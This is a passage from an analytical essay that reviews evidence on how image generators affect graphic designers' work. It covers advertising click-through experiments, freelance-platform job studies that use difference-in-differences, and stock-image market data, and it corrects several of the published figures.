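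This result is more worrying for designers than the one about prompts, because layout matters more to their job than making pictures. Only 19 of the 100 raters had any training in graphic design, so designers might have noticed differences that the others missed. But most people who look at a poster or read an article have no such training either.

The designers also did better work with LayoutShop. But if a client's own staff can now produce an equally good layout, the designer's improvement doesn't help much to win the job, and according to Autor and Thompson's theory, layout work should also pay less.

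These experiments show a narrower lead for designers, but they tested only jobs with a clear specification. Figma's participants had a picture to match, and LayoutShop's had the article's text and pictures. None compares experienced graphic designers with a client's own employees on a whole commission, from a vague request to a file for the printer. Designers may keep a much larger lead on such commissions, because they know what to ask and can tell when a picture won't work with the type.

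Software has also begun to generate clarifying questions. The planner in reComposer prompted the account manager to describe the lighting in the shop and the engineer to say what a character should wear. Neither had considered these details, and the account manager called the questions "very intelligent". A designer also starts by asking questions when the festival organiser requests something warm.

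## Tests of whether AI-made or AI-edited advertisements work better

Clients who rate an advertisement, as in the DALL·E 2 experiment, can only guess how the public will react. Online advertisers can count clicks instead. The click-through rate, the share of an advertisement's appearances that end in a click, is often below 1 percent, so researchers need many thousands of views to tell whether a picture drew more clicks because it was better or by chance.

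In an early test, reported in *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2024) ran eight banners in a live campaign. Seven used pictures from different image generators, and one used a stock photograph that an online marketing professional had picked. The DALL·E 3 banner had a click-through rate more than 50 percent higher than the photograph's, and its picture cost 225 times less. But the eight banners drew only 907 clicks in total, about 113 each on average, and the 50 percent difference is between the best of seven generated pictures and a single photograph.

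The researchers also gave freelancers and image generators the same briefs and had about 1,600 people judge the results. DALL·E 3 clearly beat the freelancers on five of ten measures and was slightly ahead on the others. A freelancer's picture cost about $100, enough for 2,500 pictures from DALL·E 3. Both tests compared generators with people, but neither included a designer who edited a generator's pictures.

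### Advertisements altered by AI and advertisements made by AI

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared new advertisements made by AI with experts' advertisements altered by AI. In their lab experiments, the new advertisements beat the experts' work, but the altered ones didn't. The team, from New York University and Emory University, then added a live campaign. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports that advertisements made wholly by AI raised click-through rates by up to 19 percent over the experts' versions, while AI-altered ones brought no significant improvement.

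MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment* describes how the study worked. The researchers started with a beauty retailer's old advertisements, all made by human experts. They created altered versions by having Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or DALL·E add a face, a nature scene or an artistic filter while keeping the original layout. They created the AI-made versions from written prompts, and the generator sometimes redesigned the product's packaging too. Nearly 700 people judged the advertisements in the lab, and the researchers also ran the advertisements on Google for four months. The click-through rates in the table come from *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by Dataïads, which sells software for generating advertisements.

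| Advertisement | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's original, no label | 3.73% |
| Expert's original, altered by AI, no label | no significant gain |
| Made wholly by AI, no label | 4.44% |
| Altered or made by AI, with a label disclosing it | 2.56% |
| Made by AI, then edited by a designer | not tested |

The campaign had 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks, spread over ten kinds of advertisement. If each kind got an equal share of the views, and the 19 percent gain compares two of them, the true gain could plausibly be from about 5 to 33 percent. AI-made advertisements therefore probably did draw more clicks in this campaign.

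The altered advertisements failed partly because they looked less real. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the researchers say this is because a generator that has to fit a new face or background into an existing layout can't choose the composition, colours and perspective to go together. A designer could have corrected some of these mismatches, and newer editing models might make fewer.

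The last row of the table matters most for the claim that design work will shift to editing. In the usual combined workflow, a designer edits the generator's pictures, as with the festival poster. For the altered advertisements, the generator changed the expert's work instead, so the experiment didn't test whether people improve AI's work by editing it.

Commentators have missed that nobody in the experiment refined the AI-made advertisements. Dataïads recommends letting AI create the advertisement and having people refine it, as though the study had found that this works best. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it. The only human direction came from the researchers, who wrote the prompts. If anything, the 19 percent result is evidence that prompts written by academics, with no editing by a designer, can be enough to beat a retailer's old advertisements.

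### What a label costs

The study's other well-known figure is a 31.5 percent lower click-through rate for advertisements that disclosed the use of AI. This compares labelled AI advertisements (2.56 percent) with unlabelled human ones (3.73 percent), so it combines the effect of the label with any effect of the picture. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* presents it as the effect of telling consumers.

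Measuring the effect of the label alone requires comparing the same kind of AI advertisement with and without it. If the 2.56 percent rate applies to advertisements made wholly by AI, the label lowered their rate from 4.44 percent, a fall of 42 percent. In the lab, people also gave identical pictures lower ratings when they knew AI had made them.

The penalty applied to altered advertisements as well as wholly generated ones. A labelled advertisement in which a generator only extended the sky might therefore lose as many clicks as one that was entirely generated. That would give some advertisers a reason to hire designers who don't use generators at all. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, so the penalty matters in practice, although viewers may stop minding labels once they are common.

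### Generated pictures that look human-made

Viewers can also suspect AI without a label. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues studied this in *AI in disguise* (2025), using data from Taboola, which places advertisements on sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave its advertisers a free image generator based on Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers looked for "sibling" advertisements, which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign, some with generated pictures and some with human-made ones. They found 4,633 from 202 advertisers.

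The generated pictures had an overall click-through rate of 0.76 percent, against 0.65 percent for the human-made ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared sibling pictures. They then had five online workers judge how artificial each picture looked. In the table, pictures the raters were unsure about count as not looking AI-made.

| Picture | Doesn't look AI-made | Looks AI-made |
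|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These are again simple averages. The researchers' statistical model compares siblings and allows for differences in the pictures and captions. Let a be how artificial a picture looks, from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). The model then estimates the advantage of a generated picture over a human-made one that looks equally artificial:

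change in the log odds of a click = 0.287 − 0.518·a

At a = 0, a generated picture gets about 33 percent more clicks. The advantage disappears at a = 0.55, and at a = 1 the generated picture gets about 21 percent fewer clicks. The average generated picture scored 0.49, close to 0.55, which explains why the researchers found no overall difference.

An editor could perhaps earn a fee by making generated pictures look less artificial, for example by toning down the strong colours that made raters suspect AI. But the researchers observed finished pictures and didn't have anyone alter them. A picture with a mangled hand may look artificial and also put people off for other reasons, so toning down its colours wouldn't necessarily bring more clicks.

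There are also quicker ways to get a picture that looks human-made. Raters thought 47 percent of the unedited generated pictures were likely or definitely human-made. Taboola's tool offered several versions at once, so an advertiser could choose the most natural one in a minute. Adjusting the colours takes little longer, and software could do it automatically.

An editor would also struggle to find a reliable way to make pictures look less artificial. The visual features that Exner and colleagues measured explain only about 12 percent of the variation in how artificial the pictures looked. In the January 2025 version of the paper, pictures with high beauty scores looked more human-made, but by February 2026 the abstract of Netzer's talk on the same advertisements, *AI in Disguise* (2026), listed beauty as a sign of AI.

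The data also can't be used to test how well edited AI pictures work, because Exner and colleagues could identify a generated picture only if the advertiser used it exactly as Taboola's tool had made it. If someone improved it in Photoshop and uploaded it again, it counted as human-made. Taboola's staff and advertisers told the researchers that uploading AI pictures by hand was rare.

A human-made advertisement wasn't necessarily made by a designer. One example in Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues' *AI in disguise* (2026) has the headline "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!", and many advertisers of this kind probably used stock photographs. Smaller and less experienced advertisers, who are presumably also the least likely to pay an editor, gained more from the generated pictures than large ones did.

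Newer generators make more convincing pictures. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports that in a small test with models from 2024 and 2025, people still sometimes noticed that the pictures were AI-made. The work of editing pictures to hide this will probably shrink further as models improve.

### A system that learns which pictures get clicks

*Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, a paper by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura in the journal Marketing Science, tested a system that automated much of the work of choosing pictures for an outdoor-activities company's Instagram advertisements. The system made landscape backgrounds, and Daviet and Nishimura (2026) explain in their *Online Appendix* how it searched for good ones.

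1. It describes every picture in numbers. The researchers turned about 136,000 landscape photographs into maps of sky, trees, water and so on, and trained a network to summarise each layout in 48 numbers. Another 256 numbers describe the style. Changing any of the 304 numbers gives a slightly different landscape.
2. Two more networks make predictions from those numbers. One predicts the click-through rate, and the other predicts the chance that the company's managers would accept the picture as right for the brand.
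3. The system chooses what to test next. It keeps 128 versions of each network, all plausible given the results so far, and looks for a batch of pictures whose results would tell it most about where the best ones are. Early on, this can mean testing a picture that it doesn't expect to win.
4. The pictures run as real advertisements, and managers mark which ones are acceptable. The system gives more weight to the versions that predicted the results well, and goes back to step 3. It went through nine rounds.

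The need to fit the brand made the search much harder, because the pictures with the highest predicted click-through rates overlapped only a little with the ones managers were most likely to accept. A system that optimized only for clicks would have produced many pictures the company wouldn't use.

According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), the trained AI system's final set of pictures had an average click-through rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for a professional designer's set and 0.78 percent for pictures from an AI system that aimed only for beauty. The trained system's rate was about 50 percent higher than the designer's and 26 percent higher than the other AI system's. Much of its lead over the designer seems to come from learning what viewers and managers liked, not from generation alone. A designer could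 use the same click data, although few could keep track of 304 numbers.

Eighteen months later, the company ran the AI pictures again without retraining the system. They got 3.38 percent, against 3.24 percent for its current human-designed campaign. INFORMS, which publishes the journal, says this confirms that what the system learned still applied. But the AI pictures' lead had shrunk from 50 percent to 4 percent, though this time they were compared with different human work and in a busy booking season. Both tests involve one company and one kind of picture, landscape backgrounds, which are easier to generate than a shampoo bottle with the right label.

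People still had a role in this system, mainly approving pictures, but they didn't have to retouch them for the system to win. Another team trained an image generator directly on advertising goals such as attention and interest in buying. Two of the team's members work at the University of Hamburg, which says the generator's pictures often beat traditional advertising. The university doesn't expect agencies to disappear, because somebody still has to understand consumers and have ideas.

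### People and AI working on the same advertisement

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, came closer to testing a combined workflow. They randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write and edit text, choose pictures and make new ones with DALL·E 3. Its human partner could change any of this, and only the human could submit the advertisement.

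The teams made 11,024 advertisements. People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more per person and better text, but pairs of people produced better pictures. Ju and Aral then ran advertisements from both kinds of team on X, where the ads appeared almost five million times. Overall, the two kinds of team did about equally well. Ads with better text got more clicks. Better pictures seemed to lower the cost per click, but that result could be due to chance.

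This suggests that human judgement about pictures still helped when the generator was DALL·E 3. But the participants were members of the public, and they mostly chose pictures rather than repairing them. People with an AI partner also made 73 percent fewer direct changes to the text. They delegated the work more than they edited it, which made their advertisements more alike.

A direct test of editing would be fairly simple. Researchers could have designers edit copies of generated advertisements, then show the edited and unedited versions to randomly chosen viewers. With a typical click-through rate of 0.7 percent, they would need at least 220,000 views of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent improvement. An advertising platform could supply that many in a day. Researchers would also have to record the designers' hours, because the extra clicks may not be worth the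 cost of editing.

### What clicks leave out

Suppose a designer charges $50 an hour and spends three hours editing a generated picture, the edit raises clicks by 10 percent, and each click is worth 50 cents to the client. (These figures are invented.) The edit costs $150, so it has to bring 300 extra clicks to break even. The unedited version would therefore need at least 3,000 clicks, or about 420,000 views at Taboola's average click rate. The average advertisement in Exner and colleagues' full data had about 54,000 views. On these figures, the same 10 percent increase would cover the cost of editing for a national shampoo campaign but not for an ordinary advertisement on a news site.

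The four cents for a DALL·E 3 picture doesn't include the labour of prompting, choosing and getting approval, and neither does the price of a Midjourney subscription for the trading cards. Daviet and Nishimura's system also needed managers to judge pictures, and the company had to show untested ones to real customers. But a client who hires a designer also has to write a brief and approve the result, so AI adds approval work only if there are more pictures to check.

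An ad that gets more clicks doesn't necessarily produce more sales. For campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often a click led to one, but their test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The live campaign in the New York University and Emory study measured only clicks.

Some evidence suggests that AI-generated advertisements are less effective for a brand even when viewers don't notice the AI. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test of ten pairs of AI-generated and human-made advertisements for brands such as Visa and TurboTax. Only 13 percent of people who saw an AI advertisement were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, the same share as among people who saw a human-made one. Yet the AI advertisements did worse on measures that the research company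 Ipsos has checked against sales. Peruta (2026), in *Research*, reports the same pattern among 3,000 American consumers, apparently from the same project.

This counts against the theory that AI pictures fail only when they look artificial. But ten pairs is a small sample, and weak ideas in a few of the AI advertisements could explain the gap. Kantar's *Rethinking AI-generated advertising*, based on surveys and facial reactions to hundreds of advertisements that used AI in some way, concludes that AI guarantees neither success nor failure. However, in older research by the consumer-data company NIQ, AI advertisements reinforced what people already associated with a brand but activated memory less strongly than traditional ones did, according to Trade Magazin's *AI-Generated Ads May Have A Negative Effect On Consumer Perceptions*. If this is also true of current models, an AI advertisement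 could attract clicks at first but leave fewer people remembering the brand a year later. None of the studies that counted clicks followed customers for long enough to test this.

An advertisement can even get more clicks by showing the product inaccurately. When AI redesigned the cosmetics packaging as well as the advertisement, the click-through rate rose by about another 15 percent. A retailer can't use that result unless it also changes the real package, because customers would otherwise receive a different bottle from the one they clicked on. *Multi-Object Advertisement Creative Generation* (Gao, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats showing products faithfully in realistic scenes as a central difficulty of generated advertising. Its program lets the advertiser adjust the settings for individual pictures and is designed for people with no expertise in image generators. Checking that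 the bottle has the right cap and label is an editing task, but the client may do it without a designer.

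## Paid commissions on freelance platforms

A client who finds a generated picture good enough may stop hiring designers without telling anyone. Freelance platforms such as Upwork record some of these decisions, because clients there advertise one small job at a time and can stop whenever they like. Four studies used such records to measure how paid image work changed after generators became public in 2022. Their results range from a sharp fall in jobs to a boom, so it is important to know what each study counted.

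### Measuring a fall against other work

All four use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose clients post 1,000 design jobs a month before the generators arrive and 800 a month a year later. Over the same year, monthly posts for data entry, which image generators can't do, fall from 500 to 450, perhaps because the economy has slowed. If design posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been 900. The estimated effect of the generators is therefore a loss of 100 posts a month, or 11 percent.

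Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn this comparison of ratios into a subtraction:

ln(800/1,000) − ln(450/500) = −0.223 − (−0.105) = −0.118

Since e^(−0.118) is 0.89, this again means 11 percent fewer posts. A log difference is close to the percentage change only when it is small. A difference of −0.7, for example, means a fall of about 50 percent rather than 70.

The estimate assumes that design and data entry posts would have moved in parallel without the generators. Researchers can check this only for the period before the generators appeared. If clients also began using AI for data entry, the method would understate the loss in design. If data entry grew sharply for an unrelated reason, the method would overstate the loss. The 11 percent is also smaller than the total drop in the example, where designers lost 20 percent of their posts.

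### Fewer jobs for designers on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used data on about 81,000 Upwork freelancers to compare those who offered design, image editing or art with those in less affected occupations, before and after OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022. Relative to the others, the designers and artists got 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. According to the Brookings article *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the study's data cover only the first six to eight months after the AI releases it examined, and the losses were still growing.

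The 2.1 percent figure probably understates the fall in jobs. In an average month about three-quarters of the freelancers started no job, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function that accepts zeros. Its results don't translate neatly into percentages when most of the entries are zero. The chance of getting any job in a given month is easier to interpret. It fell by 1.4 percentage points, which is roughly 6 percent of the whole-sample average of 24 percent. Among freelancers who did get work, monthly income didn't clearly change.

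Freelancers who had earned more in the past lost a larger share of their income. The study's estimates imply that a designer who had earned $100 on Upwork before April 2022 lost almost nothing, one who had earned $1,000 lost about 8 percent of monthly income, and one who had earned $10,000 lost about 14 percent. (The paper describes an extra loss of 3.3 percent for each 1 percent of past earnings, but the scale is logarithmic, so past earnings must nearly triple to produce that extra loss.) Freelancers with higher success rates, or whose earlier clients had asked for more experience, also lost more. A "Top Rated" badge or a high hourly rate made no clear difference.

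This counts against the argument that clients will go on paying for superior judgement. Hui and colleagues suggest that generators may help weaker freelancers catch up, or that the better ones kept their prices high while a cheap alternative appeared. The first explanation fits Autor and Thompson's theory of what happens when a job loses its expert tasks, and the experiments in which Figma Make and LayoutShop narrowed designers' lead. But Hui and colleagues couldn't test it because they couldn't see who was using AI. Many designers now use AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used it.

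Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so the sample also leaves out anyone who had closed an account by then. Designers who had lost all their clients were presumably the most likely to leave, which would make the true losses larger than estimated. The study also can't separate a fall in clients' demand from a change in how much work freelancers looked for.

### Fewer posts for graphic design and 3D models

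Counting job posts avoids the problem of missing freelancers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. They grouped the posts by requested skills and analysed 1.2 million of them, covering eight kinds of work. To study the effect of image generators, they compared posts for graphic design and 3D modelling with those for data entry, video and audio, before and after July 20, 2022.

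The paper reports 18.5 percent fewer posts for graphic design and 15.6 percent fewer for 3D modelling, or about 17 percent fewer for the two together. Readers can reproduce this result from the paper's summary figures, which give the average logarithm of the number of posts per country and week.

| Kind of work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
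| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
| Audio | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

Posts for data entry, video and audio work fell by an average of 0.15 log points. Subtracting this change from the change in graphic design leaves −0.21 log points, or 19 percent fewer posts, almost exactly the published estimate.

The estimated fall in graphic design posts depends heavily on the comparison category. It is about 10 percent relative to data entry alone and about 25 percent relative to audio, but audio is a poor comparison because many countries had few or no audio posts in a given week. With a model designed for counts, the estimated fall is 12 percent for graphic design and 3D modelling combined. Two other methods give 16 and 17 percent for graphic design.

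The platform's totals suggest a much smaller effect. Graphic design rose from 22.15 percent of posts before the generators to 24.29 percent afterwards, partly because posts for writing and software were falling quickly. The comparison categories of data entry, video and audio together rose from 12.18 to 13.51 percent. The number of graphic design posts per comparison post therefore fell by only about 1 percent, from 1.82 to 1.80. Without video, which was growing fast, the ratio rose slightly.

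The published estimate is larger because it gives each country the same weight, however few posts it has, and does the same for data entry, video and audio. It is reasonable for the average country, but a freelancer who can work for clients anywhere depends more on the total, which shows little sign that design did worse than the comparison work.

The 17 percent fall in job posts took a year to develop. In the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the fall was about 13 percent, according to Imperial College London's summary of the research. Clients may hire someone for as few as a quarter of the jobs they advertise. If they mainly dropped posts that would not have led to a hire, designers lost less than 17 percent of their work.

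### A study that found no clear change

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023. It focuses mainly on ChatGPT, but an appendix compares narrow markets for image skills with markets for skills that have little to do with language models.

Between July and November 2022, the number of image jobs hardly changed relative to the others, with a margin of error from an 8 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. Liu and colleagues then extended the data to August 2023 and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, in case the publicity had made clients try image generators too. Image jobs fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, with a margin of error from an 11 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. This estimate may well be too small, because the "before" period includes the first months in which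 the public could use image generators.

| Study | What it counted | Compared with | Dividing line | Change in image work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings of people still on Upwork in April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | April 2022 | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts by country and week | Data entry, video and audio | July 2022 | Posts −17% |
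| Liu and colleagues | Posts by narrow market and month | Work with little connection to language models | July 2022, then ChatGPT's release | No clear change |

The small fall on Upwork is compatible with a large fall in job posts. If clients advertise 17 percent fewer jobs and 12 percent of freelancers leave, each remaining freelancer gets only about 6 percent less work. Using April as the cutoff also dilutes the Upwork estimate, because few clients could have used DALL·E 2 instead of a designer until its release to the general public, which Demirci and colleagues date to September 2022.

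Liu and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the fall in posts because the two teams probably studied the same platform. Their datasets cover almost the same two years and contain 2,719 and 2,712 different skill tags. Yet Demirci and colleagues found a 13 percent fall before ChatGPT's release, which is outside Liu and colleagues' margin of error for roughly the same months.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted and weighted the posts. Demirci and colleagues assigned each job to the kind of work that best matched its skill tags, while Liu and colleagues counted any set of skills with an image-related tag as image work. The two teams also chose different comparison groups, and Liu and colleagues weighted narrow markets equally, rather than countries.

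Estimates ranging from no fall to a fall of about a sixth are therefore defensible for the first year. Some fall is more likely than none, because designers on Upwork also lost work. All three studies end by August 2023, so they cover generators that still garbled lettering and drew extra fingers. Liu and colleagues suggest that those generators may not have been powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs.

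### A leaked model and a boom in anime portraits

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) found in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* that orders rose sharply on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where clients commission pictures from artists, after an image generator became available there. On October 6, 2022, hackers leaked the generator of NovelAI, a subscription service specialising in anime pictures. People in China, who had had little access to foreign generators, could then run it on their own computers for free.

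The leak makes a good natural experiment because neither clients nor artists could have prepared for it. Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-length standing portraits of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model was unlikely to make well.

The paper reports that the average price of a portrait fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and total revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures can't all be right, because those changes in price and orders would reduce revenue by about 20 percent. The figures are inconsistent because the paper presents log differences as percentages.

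| | Log difference | Percentage in the paper | Correct percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | +1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | +0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The price roughly halved, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by three-quarters. These figures are consistent, since the log changes in price (−0.643) and orders (1.21) add up to the log change in revenue (0.567).

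If the lower price caused all the extra orders, the price elasticity of demand is 1.21 divided by 0.643, or about 1.9. In Bessen's model, cheaper work leaves total paid hours unchanged when the elasticity is 1 and raises them when it is higher. In the earlier example of a campaign that takes 78 hours instead of 100, an elasticity of 1.9 would raise designers' total hours by 25 percent.

But the price of any given portrait may not have fallen. Suppose clients used to order 100 portraits at 1,000 yuan each. After the leak, they still order those 100 at the old price, and new clients order another 235 simple ones at 324 yuan each. The average price falls by 47 percent, orders rise by 235 percent and revenue rises by 76 percent, as in the study, although no artist has cut a price. In that case, the 1.9 would reflect the arrival of many cheap orders rather than an elasticity.

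The difference between personal and commercial orders is consistent with this. The number of personal orders grew about nineteenfold relative to wallpapers, while their average price fell by 63 percent. Commercial orders, which allow the client to use the picture in business, rose by 48 percent, while their price fell by only 9 percent. Dividing the log change in the number of commercial orders by the log change in their price gives an elasticity of 4, but the price changed too little for this estimate to be very informative.

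Other features of the data also make the elasticity unreliable:

- The price is the lower end of the budget that the client posted, rather than the amount paid. Among completed orders, the price fell by 39 percent and the number more than tripled, which gives an elasticity of about 2.4.
- Only two categories enter the main comparison, so anything else that made portraits popular that winter, or wallpapers unpopular, would look like an effect of the leak. The paper describes commercial portrait orders as fairly stable, so their 48 percent rise relative to wallpapers suggests that wallpaper orders were falling. If clients had begun generating their own wallpapers, the comparison would exaggerate the boom.
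- The paper's standard errors, which should show how uncertain the estimates are, are around 0.000000000000002. Two categories are too few for the method it uses to calculate them, so its claims of statistical significance carry no weight.

The study is still useful evidence that a market doesn't have to shrink when image generation becomes cheap. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, so newcomers with generators didn't take over. Zhang and colleagues think some clients may have wanted generated pictures that an artist had slightly modified. Such editing would fit the shift claim, but nobody recorded how the artists made the portraits. The study also didn't measure the artists' hours. If each portrait took a third as long as before, the artists did about the same amount of work for more money.

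An anime fan who can now afford a portrait is also different from a business that needs one poster a year, and the other platform studies don't give an elasticity for businesses. Demirci and colleagues report what happened to clients' budgets for writing and coding jobs, but not for image work.

### Upwork posts and company spending in 2025 and 2026

The most recent platform figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers work well together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of work's share of all Upwork posts. The 2025 shares in the table are calculated from the changes it reports.

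| Kind of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Graphic design almost kept its share in a year when the models improved greatly, while illustration lost about a ninth of its share. One would expect this if clients can replace a picture more easily than a layout and a print-ready file. ChatGPT use shows a similar pattern. Art and illustration made up 5.9 percent of the sampled conversations but only 1.1 percent of Upwork posts, whereas graphic design made up 2.3 percent of conversations and 10.5 percent of posts. People seem to make many illustrations themselves and still pay for graphic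 design.

These figures are shares rather than numbers of posts. If the total number of posts on Upwork had fallen by 10 percent, graphic design would have lost 11 percent of its posts even though its share hardly changed. The report also has no comparison group, so it can't show that image generators caused the changes. Web design, for example, may have lost posts to programs that write code.

Chin and colleagues also compare AI-related posts with others in the same line of work. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for the AI-related posts. On hourly contracts, clients offered only about 1.5 percent more per hour, but freelancers worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore seem to be larger rather than better paid by the hour. This is encouraging for freelancers in general, but the figures combine all kinds of work, including building chatbots.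 They also can't show whether the larger projects replaced smaller ones that clients no longer post.

The evidence from company spending is bleaker. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The share of companies' spending that went to Upwork, Fiverr and similar marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the companies that bought from the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later.

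Stevens included only companies that had bought from the marketplaces in both the first and second quarters of 2022. Some would have finished their projects and stopped buying by 2025 even without AI, and the sample contains no companies that started later to offset this. The marketplaces' share of spending can also fall because a growing company spends more on other things, although spending on the marketplaces has also been shrinking since the third quarter of 2024.

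To isolate the effect of AI, Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that hadn't. For each dollar the heaviest users cut from their marketplace spending, they spent about three cents more on AI, while the next group spent 30 cents more. Stevens interprets the three cents as a large cost saving, but the figure would also be this small if most of the cut had nothing to do with AI. The heaviest users' marketplace spending was already falling before ChatGPT came out.

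The study also doesn't separate design from other freelance work, and it counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as spending on AI. So a company that replaced its illustrator with a Midjourney or Adobe subscription would appear to have cut its freelance budget without buying any AI.

### Requests for editing and repair

If design work shifts from making pictures to editing them, requests for retouching, compositing and repairing generated images should rise as requests for new pictures fall. A small fall in total demand is not enough to show this shift, and no study of platform data separates the two kinds of request.

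Hui and colleagues put design, image editing and art in one group. Demirci and colleagues' graphic design group includes posts tagged Photoshop, logo design, illustration and website design. Mihuashi's categories, such as avatars, posters and character designs, describe the finished picture, not how the artist makes it. Chin and colleagues count requests to improve AI output as AI-related posts, but they don't separate them from posts that ask for AI skills or require AI tools.

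A single total can hide very different changes. Suppose a platform has 100 design posts a week, 70 for new pictures and 30 for editing, and the total then falls to 83. (These figures are invented.)

| | New pictures | Editing and repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Both kinds fall equally | 58 | 25 | 83 |
| Work shifts to editing | 42 | 41 | 83 |

The total number of posts falls by 17 percent whether both kinds of work decline equally or work shifts toward editing. In the first case, designers do the same things as before but less often. In the second, editing grows from 30 percent of posts to about half.

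Chin and colleagues mention earlier research at Upwork, which suggested that simple jobs done with AI were becoming more common but less lucrative, while demand was growing for more complex services, including reviewing and correcting AI output. This is the closest thing to evidence of a shift, but they give no figures and don't say how much of the work was design.

The records needed to settle the question already exist. Upwork sorts client requests into more than 400 tasks, and its specialisations include "AI Image Generation & Editing", though this category doesn't separate making pictures from correcting them. Researchers could read a sample of design posts from each year since 2021 and count how many clients wanted a new picture, how many wanted an ordinary photograph retouched and how many wanted a generated image fixed. They would also need the budgets, because ten $15 requests to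 repair a generated logo would not replace the income from one lost $500 logo commission.

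## Stock-image markets and art-sharing sites

Stock-image markets and art-sharing sites record finished pictures and who posted them, rather than what clients ask for, as freelance platforms do. Most contributors are photographers and illustrators, so a fall in their output doesn't necessarily mean less work for graphic designers. Whatever caused the fall could even help designers, who buy stock pictures to use in their own work.

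### A stock site that admitted AI images

In December 2022 a large stock-image site announced it would let artists sell AI-generated pictures, and the change took effect about six months later. Artists had to label any picture made wholly or partly with AI. Because of copyright concerns, they couldn't use AI for pictures of real brands or pictures meant for news. A search for "tennis ball" could therefore bring up AI pictures, but a search for "Starbucks" should not.

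Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this rule for a difference-in-differences comparison. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, of which 395 were associated with brands, and compared brand and non-brand terms before and after the change. The abstract of a newer version appears in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

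| Change after the site admitted AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists posting images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |
| Predicted quality of new images | +1% | +10% |

The 2025 percentages are calculated from the paper's log differences. Its introduction gives a 78 percent rise in images and a 39 percent rise in sales, and Waikar (2025) repeats these figures in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, but they are log differences that were not converted to percentages.

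According to the 2026 figures, for every 100 new images artists would otherwise have posted, they posted 236, including 85 made without AI. For every 100 images buyers would otherwise have bought, they bought 182, including 72 made without AI. Subtracting these averages gives only approximate numbers for AI images, about 151 posted and 110 bought, but it suggests that they sold almost as often, in proportion to their number, as the others.

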